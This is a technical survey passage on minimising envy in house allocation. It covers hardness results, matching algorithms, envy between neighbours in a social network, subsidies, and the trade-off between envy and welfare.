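Both allocations have three envious pairs, which is the minimum. In the first, a single agent envies everybody else, while in the second, three agents each envy one person.

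The same choice came up in their simulations. With 40 houses and 30 agents who all wanted the same ones, minimising the number of envious agents left about 10 of them, each envying about 20 others. Minimising the largest number of agents that any one agent envied left about 20 envious agents, each envying about 10 others. The total number of envious pairs was nearly the same, at 192 in the first case and 188 in the second.

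### Total envy when every house is occupied

With as many houses as agents, total envy is easy to minimise. As with the envy-ratio, an agent's envy depends only on which house she gets, because every house has an occupant. If agent $i$ gets house $h$, her envies add up to

$$c(i,h) = \sum_{h'} \max\{0,\; v_i(h') - v_i(h)\}.$$

The total envy of an allocation is the sum of these costs, so minimising it is a minimum-cost matching problem between agents and houses. Fast algorithms for this problem have existed for decades.

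Suppose three agents value three houses as in the first three columns. The other columns give the costs:

| | Value of $h_1$ | Value of $h_2$ | Value of $h_3$ | Cost of $h_1$ | Cost of $h_2$ | Cost of $h_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 9 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| Agent 2 | 8 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 15 |
| Agent 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 7 | 1 |

Every agent likes $h_1$ most. Agent 1 would have an envy of 3 if given $h_2$ instead, and agent 2 would have an envy of only 1, so the matching that minimises total envy gives $h_1$ to agent 1, $h_2$ to agent 2 and $h_3$ to agent 3, for a total of 2.

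Madathil and colleagues use this method to count envious pairs. *The Degree of Fairness in Efficient House Allocation* (Hosseini, Kumar and Roy, 2024), which is mainly about combining low envy with high welfare, shows that the total amount of envy can also be minimised in polynomial time when there are no more houses than agents.

### Total envy when houses are left over

The method fails when a house can stay empty. For Kim and Lou, the formula counts 2 units of envy for anyone in a house worth 3 because of the house worth 5, even if nobody lives there. Giving them the two houses worth 3 therefore has a computed total of 4, while giving one of them the best house has a computed total of 2. The matching with the lowest computed total is the second, which has a total envy of 2, although the first is envy-free.

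The correct cost adds up envy only over the set $U$ of occupied houses:

$$c_U(i,h) = \sum_{h' \in U} \max\{0,\; v_i(h') - v_i(h)\}$$

If we know which houses will be occupied, minimum-cost matching can find the assignment with the least total envy. But there are about 138 billion ways to choose 20 of 40 houses for 20 agents, and each choice has its own table of costs.

Madathil and colleagues left open whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for this problem, even when all values are 0 or 1. Hosseini, Kumar and Roy listed it as open in 2024, and in November 2025 Hosseini, Roy and Sethia still described its complexity as unknown in general. Inamdar, Jain and Pandey (2026), in *Minimum Envy Graphical House Allocation Beyond Identical Valuations*, minimise total envy between neighbours in a social network, but only when there are as many houses as agents. In August 2026 *The Complexity of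 Minimizing Subsidies in Envy-Free House Allocation* described Madathil and colleagues' three objectives as generally hard to minimise, but it cited only their paper, which does not prove hardness for total envy.

The problem is NP-hard, and the Clique construction above is enough to prove it. The papers that call the question open do not make this short argument. Suppose $f$ connection houses have occupants, and these connections touch $s$ members. Three agents want each of these houses, so if none of them got a house she wanted, there would be $3f$ envious pairs. An agent who gets a house she wants envies no one. For a connection agent, this removes one pair. For a member agent, it removes as many pairs as she has occupied connections, which is at least one.

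Let $t$ be the number of these $s$ member agents who get a house they want. If all $s$ did, they would remove $2f$ pairs, because every connection has two ends. Each of the $s-t$ who miss out keeps at least one pair, so the member agents remove at most $2f-(s-t)$. That leaves at most $f-t$ houses for connection agents, who remove one pair each. The number of envious pairs that remain is therefore at least

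$$3f - \big(2f - (s-t)\big) - (f-t) = s.$$

So total envy is at least the number of members touched. At least $k(k-1)/2$ connection houses must have occupants, so total envy can be $k$ or less only if the network has $k$ members who are all connected to one another.

If it has such a group, and $k$ is at least 3, we can arrange the group in a circle and give each member's agent the house for her connection to the next member. Each remaining house for a connection within the group goes to that connection's agent, and everyone else gets an unwanted house. Only the $k$ connection agents whose houses went to members' agents are envious, each of one person, so total envy is $k$. In the example with four members, the minimum is 3 for the network with the triangle and at least 4 for the square.

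Deciding whether total envy can be kept at or below a given threshold is NP-complete when there are more houses than agents, even if all values are 0 or 1 and at most three agents want each house. Deciding whether an envy-free allocation exists takes only polynomial time, so the threshold question is harder unless P = NP.

The earlier argument against any approximation factor does not apply here, because it is easy to check whether the minimum total envy is zero. If values are 0 or 1 and no envy-free allocation exists, the minimum is at least 1. Total envy never exceeds $n(n-1)$, so every allocation is within a factor of $n(n-1)$ of the minimum. It is not clear from these results how much better a fast algorithm could do.

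### Cases with fast algorithms

The problem becomes easy when the agents' wishes have a simple structure, such as when every agent wants exactly one house. If $d$ agents want an occupied house, one of them can live in it and the other $d-1$ envy her. The best plan is to fill the unwanted houses first and then those that the fewest agents want. Suppose five agents want house A, three want B, two want C, and there are eight unwanted houses. The ten agents must therefore occupy two of the wanted houses, and choosing B and C gives a total envy of $2 + 1 = 3$. Because nobody can envy more than one person, this plan also minimises the number of envious agents.

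Another case is a street with a school at one end and a hospital at the other, where each agent wants either the first few houses or the last few. When values are 0 or 1, Madathil and colleagues have polynomial-time algorithms for all three of their measures in this case. For example, when everyone wants houses near the same end, they show that some allocation with the fewest envious agents occupies an unbroken row of houses, so one can try each possible row and use matching within it.

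Hosseini, Roy and Sethia announce a polynomial-time algorithm that minimises the number of envious agents for more general preferences along a street. It works when each agent has an ideal spot and likes houses less the further they are from it, and also when agents want to be far from something.

The problem is also easier with few agents. When values are 0 or 1, Madathil and colleagues can always reduce the list to at most $2(n-1)$ houses without changing the minimum. If there are at least $n$ houses that nobody wants, everybody can have one of those and there is no envy. If there are at least as many wanted houses as agents who want something, some group of agents can each have a house they want that nobody outside the group wants. The algorithm gives them those houses and continues with the other agents. When neither case applies, at most $n-1$ wanted and $n-1$ unwanted houses remain.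 Ten agents therefore never need more than 18 houses, and a computer can try all 43,758 ways of choosing ten.

Madathil and colleagues also show that minimising the number of envious agents, or the largest number of agents that anyone envies, is fixed-parameter tractable when there are few kinds of agent or house. Two agents are of the same kind if they want the same houses. In their random tests, however, envy was lower when there were more kinds of agent. With 30 agents, 30 houses and 15 kinds of agent, none of the 100 instances had any envy. When all the agents were of one kind, about 15 were envious on average, with 217 envious pairs.

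### Moving a few people

People often already have houses, and moving everyone is undesirable. Hosseini, Roy and Sethia therefore ask whether moving at most $q$ agents can reduce the number of envious agents by at least $k$.

Some improvements are ordinary envy cycles, and the others are chains that use an empty house. One agent moves into the empty house, another moves into the house she left, and so on until the last agent to move leaves her house empty. Such a chain can make some agents worse off, but it may still reduce envy by emptying a house that many others want.

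A chain may be useless on its own. In an example from the paper, five agents live in houses 1 to 5, and houses 6, 7 and 8 are empty. Every agent likes houses 2, 4 and 5 better than most of the others, and all five are envious. Three chains each empty one of these popular houses. Carrying out only one chain leaves all five agents envious, because the other two popular houses are still occupied, but carrying out all three removes all the envy. A method that makes one small improvement at a time would never find this solution.

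The algorithm searches for groups of chains that affect one another. It colours the agents, houses and links at random, which may separate the groups that should move from everything around them. For each group, it calculates how many agents would move and how much envy would disappear. Choosing the groups that remove the most envy within a limit on how many agents move is then a knapsack problem.

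The running time is $3^{3q(d+1)}$ times a polynomial, where $d$ is the largest number of houses that any agent ranks or of agents that rank any house. The problem is therefore fixed-parameter tractable in $q$ and $d$, and the total number of houses affects only the polynomial factor. But the exponential factor grows very quickly. With $q = 2$ and $d = 3$ it is $3^{24}$, or about 280 billion, so moving more than a few people would need an algorithm that runs much faster than its worst-case bound. A modified version of the algorithm works for total envy and for the largest number of agents that any one agent envies.

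### The smallest subsidy

Gan and colleagues' algorithm can also check whether a subsidy is needed to remove all envy, but finding the smallest such subsidy is NP-hard. Choo and co-authors proved this for general values in 2024. Madathil and colleagues report that Choo and co-authors also found the problem tractable if all agents have the same values or if the number of spare houses is bounded by a constant. *The Complexity of Minimizing Subsidies* shows that the problem is NP-hard even when all values are 0 or 1.

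For such values, if payments can remove the envy in an allocation, they need at most 1 unit of money per agent and $n-1$ units in total. The full $n-1$ units are necessary when there are $n$ houses and everyone wants the same one.

Minimising the subsidy can lead to a very different allocation from minimising total envy. Suppose ten agents all want the same six houses, and there are nine other houses that nobody wants. Total envy is lowest, at 9, when only one wanted house is occupied, because the other nine agents each envy one person. That allocation needs a subsidy of 9. If all six are occupied, four agents each envy six people, so total envy rises to 24, but a subsidy of 4 is enough. The paper proves that whenever the minimum subsidy is not zero, an allocation that achieves it gives as many agents as possible a house they want.

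The hard part is choosing houses for the other agents, who each need a payment of 1. If another agent wants one of those houses, she sees a house worth 1 that comes with 1 unit of money, so she needs a payment too, even if she already has a house she wants. Her payment may in turn make others envious. It is therefore best to choose the houses so that as few agents as possible want any of them.

Suppose two unlucky agents have to occupy two of three houses. Agents 1 and 2 want the first house, agents 3, 4 and 5 want the second, and agents 4, 5 and 6 want the third. Four agents want at least one of the second and third houses, while five want at least one house in any other pair. The paper's proof starts from the Minimum $k$-Union problem, the NP-hard problem of choosing $k$ sets from a list so that together they contain as few elements as possible. A version of the same proof indicates that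 even approximating the smallest subsidy to within a factor of about $n^{1/4}$ is hard.

The problem is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of kinds of agent when every value is 0 or 1. For arbitrary values, the paper gives a polynomial-time algorithm when there are two kinds of agent.

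## Total envy on a social network, 2019 to 2026

When there are as many houses as agents and everyone can envy everyone else, total envy is easy to minimise, because an agent's envy depends only on which house she gets. But people mostly compare themselves with colleagues, relatives or friends. If agents envy only those they are connected to in a network, an agent's envy also depends on who gets the other houses, and a single matching no longer solves the problem. In this section, an agent's neighbours are the agents she is connected to, wherever they live, and there are as many houses as agents unless stated otherwise.

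### Envy between neighbours

Agents who envy only their connections had already appeared in the work on negotiation in 2007. Beynier, Chevaleyre and colleagues studied the case where each such agent gets one item in *Local envy-freeness in house allocation problems* (2019). In their example, three gardeners work one after another, and each sees only the jobs of those who work just before or after them. The jobs are chopping a tree, mowing a lawn and trimming a hedge. Gardener 1 ranks them chop, mow, trim, gardener 2 ranks them mow, chop, trim, and gardener 3 ranks them chop, trim, mow.

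If they work in the order 1, 2, 3, they can avoid envy by having gardener 1 chop, gardener 2 mow and gardener 3 trim. Gardener 3 would rather chop but sees only the mowing, which gardener 3 likes less than trimming. If gardener 3 works in the middle instead, envy is unavoidable, because gardener 1 is envious if gardener 3 chops and gardener 3 is envious if anyone else does.

Deciding whether an allocation without envy between neighbours exists is NP-complete even on simple networks, such as a line, separate pairs, or two equal teams whose members all see one another. It is easy on a star, where the only connections are between one central agent and each of the others. The central agent must get her favourite item, and a matching algorithm can check whether each of the others can get something she likes at least as much as that item. The problem is also easy when each agent sees all the others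 or all but one.

These hardness results carry over to total envy. As with bundles of goods, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the minimum total envy within any factor unless P = NP, even when the network consists only of separate pairs of agents.

Beynier and colleagues also measured the amount of envy, using the difference in rank between two items and averaging over all connections. Apart from the averaging, this is total envy with ranks as values. A random assignment does fairly well. With many agents, its average envy is about a sixth of the highest possible value for a pair, so its average "non-envy" is about five sixths. They used this to design an approximation algorithm for maximising non-envy, but this gives no approximation factor for envy itself.

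Bredereck, Kaczmarczyk and Niedermeier (2020), in *Envy-Free Allocations Respecting Social Networks*, allowed bundles of goods and one-way comparisons, such as a manager who compares herself with her staff but whose staff don't compare themselves with her. They asked only whether an envy-free allocation exists. One-way comparisons can make the answer trivial. If nobody compares themselves with the manager, giving her everything creates no envy, even though the allocation is unfair.

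### Placing numbers on a network

Hosseini, Payan and colleagues (2023), in *Graphical House Allocation*, made total envy between neighbours the quantity to minimise. They concentrated on identical valuations, which might be the market prices of the houses. The envy across a connection is then the difference in value between the two houses. If $x_i$ is the value of agent $i$'s house and $E$ is the set of connections, the total is

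$$\sum_{\{i,j\} \in E} |x_i - x_j|.$$

The problem is therefore to place $n$ given numbers on the points of a network so that the differences along its connections add up to as little as possible.

It helps to look at the gaps between successive values. Let the values in increasing order be $a_1 \le a_2 \le \dots \le a_n$, and let $c_k$ be the number of connections between the people with the $k$ cheapest houses and everyone else. The total envy is

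$$\sum_{k=1}^{n-1} c_k\,(a_{k+1} - a_k).$$

For example, with values 1, 3, 4, 8 and 10, a connection between the houses worth 3 and 8 crosses the gap from 3 to 4 and the gap from 4 to 8. Its envy, 5, is the sum of their lengths. A placement is certainly optimal if as few connections as possible cross every gap. For these five values, such a placement exists on each of the following networks:

| Network | Crossing 1 to 3 | Crossing 3 to 4 | Crossing 4 to 8 | Crossing 8 to 10 | Minimum total envy |
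|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Cycle | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 18 |
| Star | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 14 |
| Groups of three and two, connected only across groups | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 23 |
| Complete graph | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 46 |

On a path, at least one connection must cross each gap, because otherwise the network would be disconnected. Placing the houses along the path in order of value makes exactly one connection cross each gap, so the total envy is $10 - 1 = 9$.

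On a cycle, at least two connections join any part to the rest, so the minimum is twice as high. The order 1, 3, 8, 10, 4 around the cycle achieves this minimum because the values rise from 1 to 10 along both sides.

In a star, every connection involves the centre. If the centre is not among the $k$ people with the lowest-valued houses, each of those $k$ people has a connection across the gap. If the centre is among them, each of the other $n-k$ people has one. So at least $\min(k, n-k)$ connections cross each gap, and giving the centre the house with the median value, 4, achieves this minimum for every gap. The envies are then 3, 1, 4 and 6, for a total of 14. With 3 at the centre, the total would be 15.

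The fourth network is a complete bipartite graph, in which everyone in one group is connected to everyone in the other and to nobody in her own. The best placement gives 1, 4 and 10 to the group of three and 3 and 8 to the group of two. In general, Hosseini and colleagues show that when the groups are the same size, the best placements split each pair of neighbouring values (the lowest two, the next two, and so on) between the groups. When one group is larger, it also gets some of the lowest and highest values.

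In a complete graph everyone is connected to everyone else, so exactly $k(5-k)$ connections cross each gap, whoever has the cheap houses. Every placement therefore has a total envy of 46, and minimising total envy does not help to choose between placements.

### Uneven gaps

If the house values are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to $n$, minimising total envy is the minimum linear arrangement problem, which asks how to put the points of a network in a row so that the total length of the connections is as small as possible. This problem has been known to be NP-hard since the 1970s, so minimising total envy is NP-hard too. If the largest gap between successive house values is $\varphi$ times the smallest, an arrangement with total length within a factor $r$ of the minimum gives a total envy within a factor $r\varphi$ of the minimum. But the gaps can be very uneven, which makes the problem harder.

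If half the houses are worth 0 and half are worth 1, total envy is the number of connections between people with houses worth 1 and people with houses worth 0. Minimising it means splitting the network into two equal halves with as few connections between them as possible. This is the Minimum Bisection problem, which is also NP-hard.

Uneven gaps also matter when a network consists of separate pieces. In a minimum linear arrangement, each piece can always take an unbroken block of numbers, so one can solve the pieces separately. Hosseini and colleagues show that this fails for houses, using a network made up of a connected pair and a triangle. If the house values are 0, 10, 10, 10 and 20, the best allocation gives the triangle the three houses worth 10 and the pair the houses worth 0 and 20, for a total envy of 20. Giving each piece an unbroken block would bring the total to at least 30,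 because the envy in a triangle is twice the difference between its best and worst houses.

Unbroken blocks are still optimal when all the pieces are paths, all are cycles, all are stars, or all are complete graphs of the same size. For equal-sized complete graphs, the best plan is to give the cheapest block to one group, the next cheapest to another, and so on. Suppose two villages of three people each share houses worth 1, 2, 3, 8, 9 and 10, and each person knows everyone else in her village. Total envy is lowest, at 8, when one village gets the three cheap houses and the other gets the three expensive ones. Giving one village 1, 3 and 9 and the other 2, 8 and 10 would be more equal but raise total envy to 32. Minimising total envy can therefore lead to segregation by wealth when people compare themselves only with their own group.

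For paths, cycles or stars of different sizes, the order of the blocks matters. With $r$ pieces there are $r!$ orders to try, or about 3.6 million for ten pieces. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method works for every number of pieces. To see why, suppose the flats come in several groups of ten, with identical flats within each group and different values between groups.

Groups of friends of various sizes, each forming a path, occupy all the flats. Envy can be avoided exactly when the groups can be placed so that no group is split between blocks, since a split group has two connected friends in flats of different values. With two blocks, groups of 7, 6, 4 and 3 fit, but groups of 7, 7 and 6 do not. With many large blocks, this is the bin packing problem, which is NP-complete. Again, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation factor unless P = NP.

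*Graphical house allocation with identical valuations* (Hosseini, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) extended both the hardness results and the algorithms to disjoint unions of complete bipartite graphs.

### How close an algorithm can get on connected networks

When the network is connected and valuations are identical, total envy can be zero only if all the houses have the same value. At least one connection crosses each gap between consecutive house values, and at most all of them do, so the total envy of any placement is at most the minimum multiplied by the number of connections. A tree (a connected network without cycles) has $n-1$ connections, and any network has at most about $n^2/2$.

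*Tight Approximations for Graphical House Allocation* (Hosseini, McGregor and colleagues, 2023) proved that these trivial guarantees can hardly be improved on the worst networks. For trees, the proof starts from the problem of dividing $3q$ numbers into $q$ triples that each sum to $b$. A coordinator is connected to $3q$ team leaders, and each leader is connected to her own assistants. The team for the number $s$ has $Cs$ people, where $C$ is a large multiplier. There are $Cb$ houses of each value from 1 to $q$, and one house worth 0.

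If the triples exist, the members of each team can all have houses of the same value. The coordinator takes the house worth 0, and envy arises only along her $3q$ connections, so the total envy is at most $3q^2$. If the triples don't exist, some teams must have houses of different values, and the total envy is at least $C$. The size of the network grows in proportion to $C$, but $3q^2$ stays fixed, so making $C$ large enough rules out any approximation factor of $n^{1-\varepsilon}$. Replacing the teams with groups whose members are all connected to each other rules out $n^{2-\varepsilon}$ for connected networks in general.

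This differs sharply from minimum linear arrangement, which has an exact polynomial-time algorithm for trees.

Better guarantees are possible when nobody has many neighbours. For trees, the algorithm finds a person whose removal leaves pieces with at most half the people each, and gives her the most valuable house. It divides the other houses into consecutive blocks, one for each piece, and repeats the process within each piece. If nobody has more than $\Delta$ neighbours, each round adds at most $\Delta$ connections across any gap, and there are at most about $\log_2 n$ rounds. The approximation factor is therefore about $\Delta \log_2 n$, or about 30 for 1,000 people with at most three neighbours each.

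For other networks, the algorithms arrange the people in a row so that few connections pass over any point, then hand out the houses along the row in order of value. If at most $w$ connections pass over any point, the factor is $w$. The table gives the factors' orders of magnitude, without logarithms except in the rows for trees. A planar network is one that can be drawn without crossing lines, and treewidth measures how far a network is from being a tree.

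| Connected network | Factor achieved | Ruled out unless P = NP |
|---|---|---|
| any | $n^2$ | $n^{2-\varepsilon}$ |
| tree | $n$, or $\Delta \log n$ | $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ |
| planar | $\sqrt{n\Delta}$ | $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ |
| few neighbours each | treewidth | $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ |
| planar, few neighbours each | $\sqrt{n}$ | $n^{1/2-\varepsilon}$ |
| tree, few neighbours each | $\log n$ | an exact algorithm |

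All the algorithms in the table use only the order of the house values, not the sizes of the gaps between them. The hardness results show that using the gaps could not improve the worst-case factors much, except perhaps for trees where everyone has few neighbours.

The worst cases are not typical. If each pair among $n$ people is connected with probability one half, about $k(n-k)/2$ connections join any $k$ of them to the rest. When $n$ is large, every placement is very probably close to optimal, much as in a complete graph.

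Complete binary trees, in which everyone except those in the bottom row has two people below her, remain a puzzling special case. In their first paper, Hosseini and colleagues suspected that some optimal placement always gives each person a value between those of the two branches below her. The follow-up gives a counterexample with 15 people, seven houses worth 0, three worth 1, one worth 2 and four worth 3. Following the suspected rule gives a total envy of 6. A better placement gives the person at the top the house worth 2 and fills one branch with the seven houses worth 0. In the other branch, the three houses worth 1 go to one smaller branch and the houses worth 3 go to everyone else. Only three connections then have any envy, for a total of 5.

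The rule still gives an approximation factor of 3.5. Hosseini and colleagues show that no method that ignores the sizes of the gaps can have a factor below 5/3 on these trees, but they conjecture that an exact polynomial-time algorithm exists.

### When people value houses differently

In January 2026, Inamdar and colleagues studied total envy on a network when valuations differ. If the network consists of separate pairs, the minimum total envy can be found in polynomial time when valuations are identical, but when they differ, even deciding whether an envy-free allocation exists is NP-complete.

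If every house is worth 0 or 1 to each person, however, a simple method keeps total envy across all the pairs to at most 1. It works because any pair can take two of any three houses without envy. If either way of dividing the first two houses causes envy, both people want one of them and neither wants the other. If neither wants the third house, they take the two unwanted houses. If both want it, they take the two wanted ones. If only one of them wants it, she takes it and the other person takes the house that both want.

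The method assigns houses to one pair at a time, so only the last pair may have just two houses to choose from. If somebody has no neighbours, the last pair can choose from three houses and leave her the third, and there is no envy. Otherwise an envy of 1 may be unavoidable. For example, if everybody wants every house except one, whoever gets that house envies her partner. Inamdar and colleagues leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can always find the exact minimum for pairs, or for a path, when all values are 0 or 1.

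Much of the paper concerns the number of house types. Two houses are of the same type if everybody is indifferent between them, like flats with the same floor plan in one building. With one type there is no envy, but with two the problem is already NP-hard, because the reduction from Minimum Bisection uses only houses worth 0 and houses worth 1. Having few types therefore makes the problem easier only if the network also has a simple structure.

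Suppose every connection includes at least one of a few people, such as the managers of a company. These people form a vertex cover. The algorithm tries every way of giving them house types. The others are connected only to managers, so once the managers' house types are fixed, the envy between each of the others and her neighbours depends only on her own house. A minimum-cost matching then finds the best way to assign the remaining houses. With ten managers and three types of house, there are at most $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ cases. In a star, the centre alone is a vertex cover, so there are at most $n$ cases even if all the houses are different.

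The same approach works if removing a few people leaves a group in which everyone is connected to everyone else. Once the algorithm has chosen house types for the removed people, the set of houses the group will occupy is fixed, so each member's envy again depends only on her own house.

Another algorithm suits networks with small treewidth. It works through the network in stages, recording which types of house the people on the boundary of the part already covered hold, and how many houses of each type it has used. On trees with a fixed number of types, it runs in polynomial time. The minimum total envy on trees is hard to approximate only when the number of different values can grow.

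For complete bipartite graphs, Inamdar and colleagues also state that total envy can be minimised in polynomial time for any fixed number of house types. Their proof assigns the second group's houses arbitrarily, which can fail when people in that group have different valuations, but the result is still correct. Once the number of houses of each type in each group is fixed, each person's envy depends only on her own house, so a separate matching for each group finds the best assignment.

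If all the houses are different, the algorithms take exponential time, but much less than trying all $n!$ allocations. For trees, the main factor in the running time is $3^n$, or $2^n$ if the values are moderately small whole numbers. For 20 people, $3^n$ is about 3.5 billion and $2^n$ is about a million, while $20!$ is about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$.

### Counting envious people on a network

*Minimizing Envy and Maximizing Happiness in Graphical House Allocation* (Dhar, Hota and colleagues, 2025) studies how to minimise the number of people who envy at least one neighbour. Each person either wants a given house or doesn't, and some houses may stay empty.

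Minimising the number of envious people can favour a different allocation from minimising total envy. Suppose a workplace has a supervisor connected to six assistants, and a separate ring of six colleagues who are each connected to the two beside them. Everyone wants one of the three good offices, and the other ten people get bad ones. Giving the good offices to three assistants makes only the supervisor envious, but she envies three people, so total envy is 3. Giving them to three people in a row in the ring makes two people envious of one person each, so total envy is 2.

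The two objectives coincide when each person wants exactly one house, as they do when everyone sees everyone. Dhar and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for the one-house case. It weights each pairing of a person and a house by the number of her neighbours who want that house, then finds the best allocation with a minimum-weight matching. With values of 0 and 1, the same matching also minimises total envy.

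When people may want two houses, minimising the number of envious people is NP-hard even on complete bipartite graphs. It is also NP-hard when there are as many houses as people, everyone has exactly three neighbours and everyone wants the same houses. The proof uses the problem of removing a small set of people to split the rest of the network into two equal groups with no connections between them. One group gets the houses everyone wants, so only people in the small set can be envious, and each of them counts once however many neighbours they envy.

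## Total envy against utilitarian welfare

Reducing envy often reduces welfare. When Ann has both goods, giving $g_2$ to Ben cuts total envy from 5 to 1, but welfare falls from 18 to 12 because she values it at 8 and he values it at 2.

### Where the conflict comes from

Welfare never conflicts with Feldman and Kirman's signed sum, which counts being better off than somebody as negative envy. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) still lists this version among the ways to measure envy between two agents. Suppose valuations are additive and the allocation is complete, and let $G$ be the full set of goods. The bundles together make up $G$, so agent $i$'s signed envies add up to $v_i(G) - n\,v_i(A_i)$. Adding these up over all agents gives

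$$\sum_i \sum_j \big(v_i(A_j) - v_i(A_i)\big) = \sum_i v_i(G) - n\,W(A).$$

This identity follows directly from the definitions and is not a theorem from the literature. The first term on the right is the same for every complete allocation, so each extra unit of welfare lowers the signed sum by $n$. Minimising signed envy is therefore the same as maximising welfare. For Ann and Ben, the first term is $18 + 5 = 23$, so the signed sum is $23 - 2W$. Welfare of 18, 12, 11 and 5 gives signed sums of −13, −1, 1 and 13, as in the earlier table.

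The conflict comes from the cut-off at zero. Total envy leaves out every case in which an agent prefers her own bundle to someone else's. Call the sum of these margins the total lead:

$$\ell(A) = \sum_i \sum_j \max\{0,\; v_i(A_i) - v_i(A_j)\}$$

The signed sum is total envy minus the total lead, so

$$e_{\text{total}}(A) = \sum_i v_i(G) - n\,W(A) + \ell(A).$$

When Ann has both goods, her lead over Ben is 18, and total envy is $23 - 36 + 18 = 5$. Giving $g_2$ to Ben lowers welfare by 6, which by itself would raise total envy by 12. But the transfer also lowers Ann's lead by 16, so total envy falls by 4. Sacrificing welfare reduces total envy when people's leads fall by more than the lost welfare adds to envy.

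The formula also puts a limit on the sacrifice. The total lead is never negative, so

$$W(A) \ge \frac{\sum_i v_i(G) - e_{\text{total}}(A)}{n}.$$

No allocation has a welfare above $\sum_i v_i(G)$, so a complete envy-free allocation always has at least $1/n$ of the highest possible welfare. This guarantee no longer holds when goods can stay unallocated, and the welfare loss can then be much larger.

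If everyone has the same additive valuation, minimising total envy does not conflict with maximising utilitarian welfare. Every complete allocation has the same utilitarian welfare (*EF1-Constrained Nash Social Welfare with Identical Additive Valuations*, 2026), and allocations differ only in how evenly they spread it.

### Choosing between welfare and envy

Only two of the four allocations for Ann and Ben are worth considering. One has a welfare of 18 and a total envy of 5, and the other has a welfare of 12 and a total envy of 1. The remaining two have less welfare and more envy than the second. The allocations that no other allocation beats on both measures form the frontier between welfare and envy.

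One way to choose a point on the frontier is to maximise

$$W(A) - \lambda\, e_{\text{total}}(A),$$

where $\lambda$ is the amount of welfare one would give up to remove one unit of envy. The two allocations score $18 - 5\lambda$ and $12 - \lambda$, which are equal at $\lambda = 1.5$. Below that value Ann should get both goods, and above it Ben should get $g_2$. If we used signed envy in this formula, the best allocation would be the same for every $\lambda$, namely the one with the highest welfare.

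Another way is to bound one quantity and optimise the other, for example by maximising welfare among allocations whose total envy is at most $k$. For Ann and Ben, this gives the first allocation if $k \ge 5$ and the second if $1 \le k < 5$. No complete allocation qualifies if $k < 1$.

A cap on envy can select allocations that the weighted objective never selects. Suppose Ann and Ben share three other goods, which Ann values at 4, 6 and 20 and Ben values at 1, 2 and 0. The frontier has three allocations:

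| Ben gets | Welfare | Total envy | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 30 | 3 | $30 - 3\lambda$ |
| the first good | 27 | 1 | $27 - \lambda$ |
| the second good | 26 | 0 | $26$ |

The middle allocation beats the top one only if $\lambda$ is above 1.5, and it beats the bottom one only if $\lambda$ is below 1. No $\lambda$ satisfies both conditions, so the weighted objective never selects the middle allocation and switches from the top one to the bottom one at $\lambda = 4/3$. A cap of 1 on total envy does select the middle allocation.

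The choice between a weighted objective and a cap depends on how one views small amounts of envy. The weighted objective counts every unit of envy as equally bad. A cap treats envy below the limit as harmless and any excess as unacceptable, however much welfare allowing it would add. A cap suits an institution that can say how much envy it will tolerate. For an institution that can't, any single cap is arbitrary, and computing the whole frontier between envy and welfare gives it more information for the decision.

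For bundles of goods, both methods are NP-hard. When valuations are identical, welfare is constant, so optimising the weighted objective means minimising total envy. Deciding whether any allocation meets a cap on total envy is then the threshold question. Minimising envy among the allocations with the highest welfare is trivial if each good has a single person who values it most, because only one allocation qualifies. Ties make the problem hard again, since every complete allocation qualifies when valuations are identical.

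The weighted objective is easy to maximise when there are as many houses as agents. Each agent's envy then depends only on her own house, so we can score each pairing of an agent and a house by the value minus $\lambda$ times the envy, and find the matching with the highest total score.

In *Envious Explore and Exploit*, Ben-Porat, Ganfi and Markovetzki (2025) also cap envy, but in recommendation systems where early users try out options and later users benefit from what the system learns. They measure envy as the largest difference between any two users' accumulated rewards. When rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, their algorithm keeps envy below any chosen limit. With a limit of 1, it achieves almost half of the extra welfare available to a system that ignores envy.

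### The least envy at the highest welfare

Minimising total envy is NP-hard when some houses stay empty, because an agent's envy depends on which houses are occupied. Hosseini, Kumar and Roy found that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the allocation must also have the highest possible utilitarian welfare.

In an allocation with the highest welfare, every house that an agent prefers to her own must be occupied. If one were empty, she could move into it and welfare would rise. Her envy therefore depends only on her own house, as it does when there are no spare houses. Hosseini, Kumar and Roy combine this with welfare in a single cost for giving house $h$ to agent $i$:

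$$c(i,h) = -L\,v_i(h) + \sum_{h'} \max\{0,\; v_i(h') - v_i(h)\}$$

The number $L$ is one more than the sum of all the agents' values for all the houses, so it is larger than any possible total envy. With whole-number values, one unit of welfare therefore outweighs any amount of envy. A minimum-cost matching maximises welfare and, among the matchings with maximum welfare, minimises total envy.

Suppose there are four houses. Agent 1 wants house A, agent 2 wants A and B, and agent 3 wants B. Nobody wants the other two houses. Each agent values a house at 1 if she wants it and 0 otherwise. At most two agents can get a house they want, so the highest welfare is 2. Here $L = 5$. If agent 2 misses out, she envies both other agents and the total cost is $-10 + 2 = -8$. If agent 1 or agent 3 misses out, the total cost is $-10 + 1 = -9$. The algorithm therefore gives agent 2 a house she wants.

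Their model lets agents go without a house, which the algorithm represents by adding worthless dummy houses. If everyone must have a house, the agents without one can take the empty houses. This causes no envy, because any agent who preferred one of those houses to her own would already have it.

The other end of the frontier is also easy to find when an envy-free allocation exists. Gan and colleagues' algorithm deletes only houses that no envy-free allocation can use, then gives each agent a favourite among the rest, so its result has the highest welfare of any envy-free allocation. The problem is hard when some envy is unavoidable and the aim is to minimise it regardless of welfare.

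Minimising total envy becomes hard again if we replace utilitarian welfare with egalitarian welfare, which is the value that the worst-off agent places on her house. Maximising egalitarian welfare is easy, because a matching algorithm can check, for different minimum values, whether every agent can get a house worth at least that much to her. But Hosseini, Kumar and Roy show that finding the least total envy among the allocations that maximise egalitarian welfare is as hard as finding it with no welfare requirement.

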